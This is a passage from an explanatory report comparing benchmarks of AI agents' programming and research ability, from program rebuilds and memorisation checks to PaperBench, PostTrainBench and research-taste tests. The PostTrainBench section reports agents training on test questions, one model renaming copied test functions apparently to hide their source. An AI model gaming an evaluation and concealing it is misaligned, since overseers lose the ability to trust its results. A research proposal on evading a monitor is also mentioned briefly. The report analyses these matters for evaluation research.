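| What the agent receives | Program to run, documentation, sample tests | Program to run, documentation | Written specification |
| Estimated human time | 2 to 17 weeks for gotree, up to months for the hardest | No estimate | No estimate |
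| Best result | 56%, Claude Opus 4.7, June 2026 | First program solved, GPT-5.5, a week after launch | 67.7%, Claude Opus 5, October 2026 |

Ding and colleagues took care that the specification covered everything the tests check. They also used a language model to review the failures in 744 attempts, and it flagged only 2.2% as having an outcome changed by faults in the task. The median task also has just 38 tests, so the imaginary agent with a 99.5% chance of passing each test would pass all of them about 83% of the time. This comparison is rough, since one E2E-SWE test may check more than one ProgramBench test does, but it shows that a score of 68% on one benchmark and almost zero on the other needn't reflect a difference in how much originality they require.

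### Does copied code explain the successes?

All three benchmarks mostly rebuild public software, so an agent might write out the original code from memory. Ding and colleagues measured this by splitting code into tokens, such as names and symbols, and listing every overlapping sequence of 12 tokens. If G₁₂ is the collection of sequences in the agent's code and R₁₂ the collection in the original, the share that matches is

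$$\frac{|G_{12}\cap R_{12}|}{|G_{12}|}$$

An agent whose code contains 10,000 such sequences, 6,000 of which also appear in the original, would score 60%. Requiring twelve matching tokens is fairly strict, since Liang and colleagues counted matches of only five tokens.

Three Claude models reproduced a great deal of the original code on some tasks:

| Model | Tasks with over 50% matching | Tasks with over 75% matching | Difference in success rate on tasks with over 50% matching |
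|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 30 | 13 | −0.6 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25 | 10 | +9.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 24 | 8 | +5.3 points |

Their highest matches were around 98%, so they had evidently memorised large parts of some projects. But Fable 5 did no better on those tasks than on the rest, and the two Opus models' higher scores on them could easily be due to chance, since each group had only about 25 tasks. Even if copying caused the whole 9.6-point difference for Opus 5, it would add only about 1.3 points to the model's overall score, because those tasks make up about an eighth of the benchmark.

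GPT-5.6 Sol's results are better evidence that copying isn't necessary. It solved 61.2% of the tasks, and its code never matched more than 14.4% of the original's sequences. It could still have reproduced a project's organisation from its training data while writing the code differently, which the measure can't detect.

Most of the success on MirrorCode and ProgramBench also seems to come from programming skill, though recall of exact code may help some models on some programs. On MirrorCode, models rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorisation in Epoch AI's check and failed on others that did. On ProgramBench, Yang and colleagues made agents use a different programming language from the original program's, so that they couldn't simply reproduce its code. Scores fell for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 but rose for all three GPT models.

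### Cheap to check and short on ideas

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests why agents can manage such large projects. His *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026) separates software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas from other work. He counts an idea as new if it is not already on the internet, which is close to this report's definition of a new derivation. Rebuilding a program usually falls into the first group, because the agent can check its work by running both programs and comparing their output, and people have already published ways to do most of what the program does.

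On such a task, an agent can repeatedly write tests, run its program against them and fix whatever fails. If it misunderstands how gotree handles a missing date, for example, a later comparison with the original will probably reveal the mistake. Poor decisions waste time but seldom ruin the project, so an agent with mediocre judgement can still finish if it has a large enough budget. Companies can also train models on these tasks more easily, because a computer can mark the results.

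Greenblatt estimates that agents' 50% time horizon is about 20 times longer for this kind of work than for METR's own set of tasks. If a model's horizon on METR's tasks were eight hours, its horizon on this work would be 160 hours, or four working weeks. He had expected a factor of about four. His estimate is a judgement based on his own trials and other people's demonstrations, and he considers a factor of more than 100 plausible. He also thinks the horizon at a 90% success rate is much shorter.

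Greenblatt gave agents two software projects that he believed would take people 3 to 30 years. The agents completed what he judged to be 3 to 12 months' worth of work, though the code was of low quality and he had spent an hour or two writing guidance. He used the same set-up for an AI research task, improving something that experts had already optimised well. The agents made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress on it. They were poor at finding good ideas, choosing which to pursue and deciding how long to spend on each, and they spent most of their time making small adjustments.

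The agents could also easily check whether a change had helped in the AI research task, so a lack of feedback can't be the whole explanation for their slower progress. However, this was only one task, which Greenblatt does not identify, and the estimates of progress are his own. The agents also wasted time waiting for experiments to finish, and newer models may well do better.

### One long task or many short ones?

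A reader of the Alignment Forum version of Greenblatt's post objected that the number of weeks a person would need is a misleading measure of these tasks, because a large team of engineers could take turns on a project, each working for only a few days. On a rebuild, a newcomer could choose one failing test, look at how the original program behaves, fix the difference and leave. The project might take a year of work in total without anyone needing to understand more than a small part of it. On this view, the agents' true horizon could be a few days or a week.

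The figures for gotree fit this view quite well. Epoch AI's estimate of 2 to 17 working weeks for 40 commands works out to 2 to 17 hours per command. The task doesn't divide up perfectly, because the commands share some code that someone has to design first, but most of the work probably consists of pieces an engineer could finish in a day or two.

Greenblatt broadly agreed and thought that a horizon of a few days was reasonably likely by this measure. But he pointed out that agents with such a horizon could still speed up AI research considerably if companies could divide enough of the work into small pieces. Agents are also good at picking up a project from written notes, so frequent handovers may disrupt their work less than they would disrupt people's.

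It is uncertain how much of AI research would divide up like this. Greenblatt's examples of suitable work include building internal tools and writing a fast version of an experiment from a precise specification. He thinks most research at AI companies doesn't qualify, because checking the result is expensive or someone needs good judgement to choose the idea, set up the experiment or interpret the outcome. Apte's rule for weight decay took only a few lines to program, so an agent that could write a hundred thousand lines would have saved Apte very little time.

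### New and long, but still routine

Newly written tasks and whole-program rebuilds give a forecaster evidence that older benchmarks can't. If a model solves a task whose solution has never been public, it must have worked the solution out. If an agent rebuilds gotree over 14 hours, it must be able to keep a large project in order and recover from its own mistakes, which engineering at an AI company also requires. So far, these tasks mostly provide one kind of evidence or the other. ExpertCrowd-SWE's solutions are new but typically a few hundred lines long, while the rebuilds are much longer but copy public programs.

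A benchmark of long tasks that no model has seen could still consist entirely of interpolation. The number of hours a task takes measures only how much work it involves. For example, an engineer could invent a program with 200 commands, each of which sorts, filters or converts data in a slightly different way. No model would have seen the program, and building it might take a person months, but every command would use a method from a textbook.

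To test whether a model can produce new ideas, a benchmark maker would have to show that known ideas aren't enough to solve the task. One way is to choose a problem on which experts have already taken the published methods as far as they could, and then measure any further improvement. Greenblatt's AI research task was roughly of this kind, and his agents made much less progress on it. An agent might still succeed on such a problem by tuning a familiar method more thoroughly than anyone had before, so someone would need to examine how it got its result.

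## Do research-replication suites come closer?

Some benchmarks take their tasks from machine-learning research. Depending on the benchmark, an agent has to rerun a published study, rebuild one from the paper alone, or train a better model than the one it starts with. The benchmarks differ mainly in how much of the answer the agent receives, from complete working code to little more than a score to improve.

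### Rerunning a study with the authors' code

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) has 270 tasks based on 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. The agent receives a paper's code and data and has to answer questions about the output, such as how accurate a neural network was after ten rounds of training. Each paper has three versions of the task. In the easiest, the agent gets the finished output and only has to find the answer in it. In the middle version, it also has to run the code, using a file that sets up the right software automatically. In the hardest, it gets only written instructions for running the code, so it must install the software itself and work out which command to run.

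The best agent in 2024 scored 60% on the easiest version and 21% on the hardest. In December 2025 Sayash Kapoor, one of the benchmark's makers, declared the hardest version solved after a run with Claude Opus 4.5.

Solving the benchmark is less impressive than it sounds, because every study in it was already known to be reproducible. Siegel and colleagues took the studies from CodeOcean, a site that packages research code so that others can run it, and left out any they couldn't reproduce themselves. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) describes this as a clear selection bias. Ordinary research code is less reliable. In a 2022 challenge, volunteers fully reproduced only 18 of 28 machine-learning papers that came with code and data.

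CORE-Bench also checks only whether the agent got the code's output, not whether that output supports the paper's claims. Rerunning Apte's weight-decay code would presumably show the same 30% saving. Xin learned something new by changing the experiment.

### Rebuilding a study from the paper

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can rebuild the experiments in 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference. For each paper, the agent gets the text, some clarifications from its authors, one graphics processor and internet access, but the rules forbid using the authors' own code. The agent submits a program that reruns all its experiments, and the evaluators run it on a fresh machine so that the agent can't get credit for copying the paper's numbers.

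No simple test can decide whether someone has rebuilt a study, so each paper has a rubric, which one of its authors helped to write. The rubric is a tree. At the top is the requirement that the agent reproduce the paper's main contributions. This splits into smaller and smaller requirements, until each one is something an expert could check in under 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 of these final items. Some ask whether the agent wrote the right code, some whether the code ran, and some whether the results match the paper's. Each item scores 0 or 1, and every requirement above it gets the weighted average of the scores below it:

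$$s = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

A hypothetical rubric for Apte's paper might give a weight of 2 to comparing the two decay rules and a weight of 1 to repeating the comparison on larger models. Within each part, writing the code counts 1, running it counts 1 and matching the paper's result counts 2. An agent that writes and runs the code for the first comparison but gets a different result earns 2/4, or 0.5, for that part. If it writes the code for the larger models but never runs it, it earns 1/4, or 0.25, for the second part. Its final score is (2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.25)/3, or about 42%, even though it has reproduced none of the paper's results. Starace and colleagues give this kind of partial credit deliberately, so that scores rise gradually as agents improve, but it means that a score isn't the percentage of findings reproduced.

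Grading one attempt by hand takes an expert tens of hours, so a language model does it. Starace and colleagues compared this judge with human graders on five partial replications. Its F1 score, which combines how often its passes are right with how many of the true passes it finds, was 0.83. Perfect agreement would score 1, and random marking scores 0.49. Random mistakes should partly cancel out over hundreds of items, but consistent leniency would raise every score.

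In early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 21.0%, while OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%. The agent program made a large difference. When Starace and colleagues stopped the agents from finishing early and told them to work step by step, o1 rose to 24.4% and Claude fell to 16.1%.

They also recruited eight people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning. On three of the papers, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, against 26.6% for o1. The model was ahead at first but gained little after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after about a day. The comparison is somewhat tilted towards the humans, since their score comes from the best of three attempts at each paper. Still, 41.4% is a better result than it looks. Starace and colleagues found that the original authors' code was often incomplete or had bugs, so even that code would probably score below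 100%.

All of these models are long out of date. OpenAI created PaperBench, but the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) doesn't include it among OpenAI's five current tests of whether AI can improve AI.

ResearchCodeBench, from researchers at Stanford University, covers a smaller part of the same job. It gives a model a recent machine-learning paper and its code, minus the lines that implement the new idea. The model fills them in, and tests check whether they work. In the original 2025 comparison, the best model got less than 40% of the code right. Ordinary tests are more reliable than an AI judge, but the surrounding code reveals a lot about what the missing lines have to do.

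### How much does it help to be told the idea?

In the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers compete to train a small language model, GPT-2, to a fixed level of quality as quickly as possible on eight H100s, processors widely used for AI. Between June 2024 and May 2025, they cut the time from 45 minutes to under 3. The code for every record is public, with an explanation of what changed.

Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned 19 of these records into tasks. The agent starts with the code for one record and tries to match the next. Its score is the share of the human improvement that it recovers:

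$$\frac{t_{\text{old}} - t_{\text{agent}}}{t_{\text{old}} - t_{\text{new}}}$$

If the old record is 300 seconds, the new one is 240 and the agent's time is 276, the agent has saved 24 of the 60 seconds and scores 0.4. An agent that beat the new record would score more than 1.

The agent may also get a hint about the next record. Some hints describe the change in ordinary language, some are written like a short research paper, and some are pseudocode, which sets out a program's steps without using a real programming language. Zhao and colleagues compared scores with and without hints to see how much an agent gained from someone else's idea.

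Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the human improvement on average. OpenAI's o3-mini did best with hints. It recovered 16% to 26% with the ordinary description and 12% to 25% with the short paper, depending on the agent program. With pseudocode it recovered 40% to 43%, and with all three hints together up to 46%. So o3-mini needed much of the programming worked out for it, not just the idea described in words.

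DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, probably because it tried a complicated change and broke the code, when leaving the code alone would have done no harm. Agents also had trouble building on their own work. In one test, o3-mini received every hint but had to start each task from the code it had written for the previous one. It recovered about 60% of the first improvement, about 20% of the second and none of the third.

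Today's models are much better programmers, so they would probably benefit more from a description in words. OpenAI still uses a NanoGPT task, in which the agent has one H100 and its score is the fraction of the original training time it saves. The best human solution scores 72.38%, so it trains the model about 3.6 times as fast as the starting code. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did better on this task than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but cautions that speeding up the training of such a small model doesn't show that an agent can design and run the training of a leading one.

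### Improving an open-ended score

Other suites have no particular solution for the agent to reproduce. MLE-bench, which OpenAI released in 2024, contains 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive models. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents have since earned medals in up to 47% of them. OpenAI has now replaced tasks that had become too easy or uninformative with competitions from 2025 and 2026. OpenAI says the new 72-task version is closer to saturation than the original but more informative.

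METR's RE-Bench (2024) has seven research-engineering problems, such as making a training program run faster without changing what it does. On most of them, agents can check their score as they work. METR had human experts attempt the same problems. With two hours, the best agents scored about four times as high as the humans. With eight hours, the humans were slightly ahead, and with a total of 32 hours spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the agents. As on PaperBench, the agents started quickly and then ran out of useful things to try. These results are for 2024 models. METR has since used the tasks in its time-horizon estimates.

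PostTrainBench is closer to what AI companies do. A newly trained language model, or base model, can continue a text but is bad at following instructions. Companies fix this with further training, called post-training. Rank and colleagues give an agent ten hours on a single H100 GPU to improve one of four small base models on one of seven tests. The agent has internet access but no starter code, and it chooses the training data and method. It may not train on the test questions or submit a different model. If an AI judge finds that it did either, the agent receives the base model's score.

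In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best average, 23.2%. The base models scored 7.5%, and the versions that their developers had post-trained scored 51.1%. However, the base models reached 18.1% without any training when the prompt included a few worked examples. The average also gives more weight to tests on which the developers' own post-training had gained less. About 60% of Opus 4.6's gain, recalculated from the published scores, came from two tests. Scores rose from 1.5% to 75.9% on function calling, where the model has to write a correctly formatted command for a piece of software, and from 8.5% to 25.5% on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test on which guessing would give 25%.

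Much of the gain in the March *PostTrainBench* results came from getting a model to answer in the right format. Rank and colleagues expected that reaching about 30% would be fairly easy for this reason, and that going much further would take more advanced methods. For the March results, it is therefore hard to accept the average as a measure of broad post-training competence, which is how Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page describes it.

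Newer agents have gone further. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives these results for one of the base models, Qwen3-4B:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Developer's own version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 93.5% | 47.0% | 84.0% |
| School mathematics | 75.0% | 51.5% | 82.2% |
| Short programming exercises | 56.1% | 29.0% | 70.1% |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 30.5% | 27.7% | 33.3% |
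| Health advice | 27.5% | 32.6% | 29.6% |
| Competition mathematics | 15.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| Creative writing | 13.6% | 37.2% | 49.2% |
| Weighted average | 36.5% | 30.8% | 44.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol closed about four-fifths of the gap between the base model, which averaged 4.5%, and the developer's version. That is a large advance in eight months, though it covers only one base model. The agents also have an easier job than the developer did, because they train a separate model for each test, whereas the developer had to train one model to do well at everything.

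InnovatorBench gives agents problems from 14 influential papers on language models. Each of its 20 tasks comes with a motivation, a goal, data, helper scripts and limits on time and computing (*Interaction as Intelligence Part II*, 2025). The agent can choose its own method, and the benchmark compares its result with a reference solution. *InnovatorBench* (2025) reports that the agents it tested did well on tasks that mostly involved code, but badly at planning long projects, managing computing resources and designing rewards, the training signals that reinforce desired behaviour.

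### Real experiments on a budget

The best argument for these suites is that they require parts of research that fixing a bug does not. On PostTrainBench, an agent has to decide which experiments to run, divide a fixed amount of compute among them and respond to disappointing results.

Rank and colleagues describe a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 trained a base model to write short Python programs. It collected about 203,000 training examples, removed any that resembled the test questions and started training. After nearly six hours, the training hit a time limit when it was only 38% complete. With less than four hours left, Opus 4.5 cut the data to 20,000 examples and got a model that solved 28.7% of the test questions. A final round with 30,000 examples raised this to 37.3%. An experienced researcher would have timed a few steps first and seen that the original plan would take too long. Opus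 4.5 wasted more than half its time by not doing this, but it did recover. SWE-bench can't measure either the planning mistake or the recovery.

OpenAI's *Internal Research Debugging Evaluation* comes closer to the work of an AI company. It uses 41 problems from the company's experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to solve. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of the 41. Because the problems are internal, outsiders can't check the result, but a model is also much less likely to have learned the answers from public sources. OpenAI considers debugging a key skill for speeding up research, because a bug can waste a great deal of computing. As in SWE-bench, though, somebody had already noticed each problem and found its cause.

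### Known answers and borrowed ideas

Most of the other suites use public material, and recall is a growing problem for them. Starace and colleagues thought the models of early 2025 were probably too old to have learned much from the papers in PaperBench, but that reasoning doesn't apply to newer models. In the speedrun, a model trained in 2026 may have read about all the records up to 2025, so it may already know what the hints contain even if it isn't given them. If it does better than o3-mini did without hints, the improvement could come from better ideas or from recalling published ones.

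Even when an agent doesn't remember the paper it is replicating, replication leaves out much of the thinking that research requires. A paper in PaperBench supplies the question, the method and the experiments, and reviewers have already found its results convincing. The agent still has to fill in many details, which is difficult, but it doesn't have to decide whether the project is worth doing. Replication therefore doesn't test the separate skill of predicting which of several untested ideas will work.

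Rubrics also reward agreement with the original paper, even when the paper is wrong. One PaperBench item requires results showing that removing a certain component makes predictions worse for every model and dataset tested. An agent that ran the experiment properly and found an exception would fail that item. A rubric for Apte's paper might require a saving of about 30%. Xin, who found that most of the advantage disappeared on smaller models after careful tuning, might then score worse than someone who just copied the original settings. Most PaperBench papers are probably sound, so this may not affect many items, but finding that a published result doesn't hold up is some of the most useful work a researcher can do.

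PostTrainBench avoids this problem because any permitted method that raises the score counts. But the agents mostly raised it with familiar methods. Rank and colleagues examined the training programs the agents wrote and found that every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, the standard way to train a model on examples of good answers. Only the Claude models added reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, and they used a published method for it. The agents spent most of their effort changing the data and adjusting settings, sometimes through ten versions of the same program.

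Some agents also cheated. The judge flagged 23 runs in one group of agents for training on test questions or similar violations. Claude Opus 4.6, the highest scorer, accounted for 12 of these, out of its 84 runs. In one case it renamed functions copied from the test, apparently to hide their source.

This matters for the benchmark's most striking result, in which GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's small Gemma model to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version. On the same test, with three of the four base models, the agent trained on the evaluation data, which its publisher had confusingly labelled as training data. The 89% run presumably passed the judge's check, since a flagged run would have received the base model's score, but Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge can miss violations. GPT-5.6 Sol's later win on function calling makes it more plausible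 that an agent could achieve such a result without training on the evaluation data.

Scores can also rise because people design better agent software. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several projects that improved PostTrainBench results by giving agents a more structured way to plan, prepare data and keep records. RSI-Dojo generates many similar tasks to train models on. This training may make agents actually better at post-training, which would be valuable to an AI company, but it would also make the score a poorer guide to how well they do other kinds of research.

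### Replicating, optimising and discovering

The speedrun illustrates the difference between three things these suites can measure. An agent that follows a hint to match the next record is *replicating* a known result. One that makes training faster by any means it can find is *optimising*. *Discovering* goes beyond recall and interpolation, and *ProjectionBench* (Lew, Cao and Buehler, 2026) adds that the result must also be consistent with established knowledge.

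Optimising sometimes leads to discovery. One human speedrun record introduced Muon, the training method that Apte later used, and other researchers later showed that it helps with much larger models. Another record came entirely from installing a newer version of PyTorch, the software that runs the training. Both records reduced the training time, so a shorter time doesn't show that a record contained a new idea.

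AI systems, too, can improve their scores with or without discovering new algorithms. Rank and colleagues cite AlgoTune, a benchmark on which language models made numerical programs moderately faster but invented no new algorithms. They contrast those models with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that discovered new algorithms by repeatedly modifying and testing programs. A forecaster who saw only that both had improved their scores would miss this difference, which is the most important one between them.

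To find out whether an improved score came from a new method, an evaluator has to isolate the part that might be new. Suppose an agent's post-trained model scores 36%, and the agent used an unfamiliar training rule. The evaluator should replace that rule with the standard one, keep the same data and put as much effort into tuning the settings. If the score drops to 25%, the rule probably matters. If it drops only to 35%, the improvement came from something else or the difference is chance, since the leading agents' averages in March typically varied by about two points from run to run. Xin's comparison shows why the standard rule needs equal tuning.

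The evaluator also has to find out where the method came from. The agent's records show which papers and programs it looked up, and a literature search may turn up an earlier version, such as Defazio's use of the formula that later appeared in Apte's paper. Neither can prove that the idea was absent from a closed model's training data. An open model with public training data would allow a much better check, because researchers could search all of that data. Specialists could also help by judging whether the method follows obviously from standard techniques, though they might disagree.

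A method that works outside the setting where it was developed is more likely to be a real advance, and less likely to be a trick that exploits one test. Muon, for example, also worked on larger models. Evaluators could test an agent's training rule in a similar way, on base models and tests that the agent had never used. Passing would rule out many accidental gains, but it wouldn't establish that the rule was new, since old methods can work widely too.

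Most leaderboards collect none of this evidence. OpenAI's shortened version of PostTrainBench even caps the score at the level of the developer's own model, so an agent that found a much better method would score the same as one that only matched that model. Rank and colleagues read the programs their agents had written and found that the agents were mostly tuning familiar methods.

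## Can research judgement be tested?

A PostTrainBench score can't show how well an agent chose its experiments, because the score also depends on how well the agent writes and runs code. Several groups have therefore tried to separately measure what they call research taste, the skill of choosing which questions, ideas and experiments are worth the effort. *TastyBench* (2025), an early attempt, divides research taste into strategic taste, for choosing a problem, and tactical taste, for choosing how to approach it.

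### Getting more from the same processors

Suppose a team's processors can handle 20 experiments a month and one idea in ten works, so the team finds about two improvements a month. An agent that writes the code instantly won't change this if the processors are already busy. But a researcher who can recognise and skip half of the bad ideas raises the share of experiments that work to about 18%, which gives the team between three and four improvements a month. To do as well without better judgement, the team would need about 80% more processors.

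Taste may matter even more as models get better at producing ideas. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) argue in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* that once models generate hundreds of ideas, the bottleneck becomes deciding which to test.

To score research judgement, an evaluator needs a standard to compare it against. The main candidates are expert preferences, experimental results and later citations.

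### Do models agree with experts?

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 new proposals, starting from 93 written by humans. One was to test whether a model can evade a monitor more easily if it can observe side effects of the monitoring software, such as delays. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their scores in pairs and then revised them.

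Before the discussions, the researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs that one researcher, after discussion, had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. They estimated human accuracy at 77% by comparing that researcher's choices with scores from researchers who had not been in the same discussion.

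Claude Fable 5 was the best of the 19 models, with 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest. A model that guesses on 92 pairs has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{92}}\approx 0.052$$

or about 5 points, so 95% of guessers would score between roughly 40% and 60%. Fable 5 is right at the edge of that range. It was also the best of many, and if 19 models all guessed independently, at least one would reach about 60% roughly half the time. The real uncertainty is larger still, because some proposals appear in ten pairs, and a model that badly misjudged one of those could lose 11 points. The 17-point gap between Fable 5 and the human estimate is harder to attribute to chance, though the overlapping pairs weaken that evidence too.

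Fable 5's 60% combines two very different results. Baig and colleagues report that it scored 69%, clearly better than guessing, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. That implies it got only about four of the other 18 pairs right. In those pairs, both proposals answered the same question, and the models tended to favour whichever answered it more directly, although the instructions told them not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on the 18 pairs rose by 17 points. Fable 5 may therefore have more taste than its total suggests, but the groups of pairs were small and nobody has repeated the finding on new pairs.

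The researchers had 90 minutes to read and score 15 proposals and another 60 to discuss them, or ten minutes per proposal in total. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong objected that this was too little time to form a considered opinion, and that Fable 5 had also used very few tokens and apparently couldn't search the web. A researcher deciding how to spend the next four months would presumably read some of the earlier work first.

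Another reader pointed out that only the humans could discuss their answers. One of the benchmark's makers agreed that it would be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. This person had left out a discussion between models because a reasoning model should be able to use extra thinking time at least as well as a discussion. That is plausible for Fable 5, which improved with more effort, but the other models didn't consistently improve.

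The main problem with this kind of answer key is that nobody carried out the proposals, and more time would not solve that. In the recorded discussions, the most common source of disagreement, at 23%, was different expectations about things like how well a technique would generalise. Experiments could settle some of those disputes, and might show that the confident researcher was wrong.

### Predicting which idea will win

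In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) used experimental results as the answer key. They collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of tricking a model into breaking its safety rules. They counted an idea as better if it won on more of the paper's benchmarks, and required at least three benchmarks per pair. They compared results only within the same paper so that differences in experimental settings between papers wouldn't decide the winner.

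Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 of these pairs and gave it a tool for searching earlier papers. It then picked the winner in 77% of 1,585 new pairs. Without the training, it scored 51.9%, which may reflect some skill, although they describe it as no better than guessing. They asked each model about every pair twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and marked it wrong if it contradicted itself. Random guessing would score 25% under this rule.

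Twenty-five researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with text, provided a human comparison. For each of 45 pairs, five of them who knew the topic gave a judgement, taking about nine minutes each. The majority was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), while the trained system was right on 29 (64.4%). Even a panel of the best expert on each topic, chosen after the results were known, reached only 60%.

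Wen and colleagues call this a large margin, but it is only seven pairs, and 29 out of 45 is only just distinguishable from guessing. The experts' answers matched their own group's majority 75% of the time on average, not much more than the 69% expected from five people guessing at random. The results are stronger evidence that experts find these choices very hard than that the system is much better at them.

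The 77% is far too high to be luck on 1,585 pairs, so the question is whether the system found the answers in some illegitimate way. Wen and colleagues took several precautions against this:

- At least one idea in every test pair came out after GPT-4.1's training data ended in June 2024.
- The search tool could find only papers from before that date.
- The descriptions of the ideas left out all results.

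They also tested whether the system relied on shortcuts. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas made little difference, and the system did about as well when the older idea won as when the newer one did. They then had a language model suggest hundreds of other features, such as more complicated mathematics. On average, the system scored 81.3% when a feature pointed to the winner and 68.5% when it pointed to the loser. The system evidently uses such features, or something associated with them, but doesn't depend on them.

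Using published papers creates another problem, because authors seldom publish a method that loses to existing ones, while most ideas a company considers have not been filtered this way. Wen and colleagues therefore tested the system on 33 comparisons between an unpublished idea and its baseline. It was right on 21 (63.6%). This is their fairest test and their weakest result, since coin tosses would do at least as well about 8% of the time.

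### Choosing a whole series of experiments

Researchers usually run an experiment, learn from it and choose again. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), from P-Zero Research, tested this kind of tactical taste. Each of its eight private tasks sets a problem, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model, and the aim is to get the highest score with 40 hours on one H100 processor.

The model under test acts as the researcher but writes no experiment code. It describes an experiment in words, and a second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, programs it, runs it and reports the result. The 24 human experts had the same coding agent and limits, but no AI help in designing experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline.

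One test measures research taste by how much computing the researcher needs to reach a given score. If an expert needs 40 hours of computing and the model needs 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. On the four tasks reported separately, Claude Opus 5 was about level with the experts, with a multiplier of 1.12. Opus 5.5, which refused to attempt one of the eight tasks, reached 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because there are few tasks and results vary greatly between them.

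The leading models' multipliers have doubled about every three months since December 2025. But when Jaffe and Sherburn compared only final scores, not speed, the doubling time was 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The two measures can differ this much because progress on a task usually slows down. A model that matches the expert's final score after 20 hours has a multiplier of 2, even if it improves that score by only another 2% in the remaining 20 hours. Such a model would save a company a good deal of computing without taking the research much further than the expert did.

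Models and people also worked differently. The strongest human researchers began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. This may do little harm on a task with a reliable score and plenty of attempts. But in a project where each run takes a month, a researcher who mistakes luck for an improvement could spend the next several runs building on it.

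Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks to be easy to score, so they also hid the score on four of them. The models had to guess what would count as success and build their own tests. The multiplier for Opus 5 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the multiplier for the much weaker Opus 4.5 fell by a similar proportion. With four tasks, neither fall is statistically significant, and the comparison is unfair to the models because the experts could see their scores. Still, the results suggest that some of what looks like taste is the ability to work towards a clear score.

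### Why citations are a weak answer key

*TastyBench* tried to test strategic taste, which *TasteVal* leaves out because it supplies the problem. It selected 38 papers about improving training methods from a collection of early 2024 papers on reinforcement learning for language models, and ranked them by how quickly they accumulated citations over the first 15 months. Models then read a short description of each method and judged the papers two at a time, which produced a second ranking to compare with the first.

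Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally bad at this, and longer descriptions hardly helped. Gemini did better, scoring 0.525, when it could read each paper's whole introduction and methods section, but those sections often discuss the results. No people took the test, so *TastyBench* can't show whether the models were worse than human researchers or whether the task is close to impossible.

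Citations partly reflect usefulness, since researchers tend to cite methods they build on. But they also cite papers because the authors are famous, the topic is fashionable or the code is easy to install. A warning against a method can be as useful as a new method and attract far less attention. If Xin's comparison stopped ten teams from adopting a change that would hardly help them, it would save a lot of computing, but most of those teams would have no reason to cite it. Recognising complete failures is also a large part of research taste, but *TastyBench* didn't test this because it included only papers with at least 20 citations.

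Another weakness is that a model may have learned from its training data which papers became popular. *Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by giving models only the evidence available up to a certain date and asking them to forecast later citations and changes in what researchers work on. A model could still do well by predicting what will be fashionable.

### METR's judgement tasks

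Some research questions can't be checked against a quick experiment or a published result. For example, people who study the risks of future AI systems often have to decide which arguments are sound before anyone can test them. METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included two tasks of this sort.

*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, describes two tasks. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, even though the same update showed that time horizons were still growing quickly. METR had also included a set of conceptual arguments in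 its September evaluation of Opus 5.5.

A count of useful designs is a coarse measure, because a nearly finished evaluation and a hopeless one both add nothing to it. The count would also be easier to interpret if we knew how many designs by human researchers the same staff would accept. When METR had maintainers review patches without knowing who had written them, the maintainers rejected almost a third of the human-written patches. Zero is still a poor score for models that can rebuild large programs, and designing an evaluation is a normal part of AI research.

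### Why the results differ

The four tests with a published answer key or baseline give very different impressions of how models compare with people:

| Test | Answer key | What the model can learn from | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
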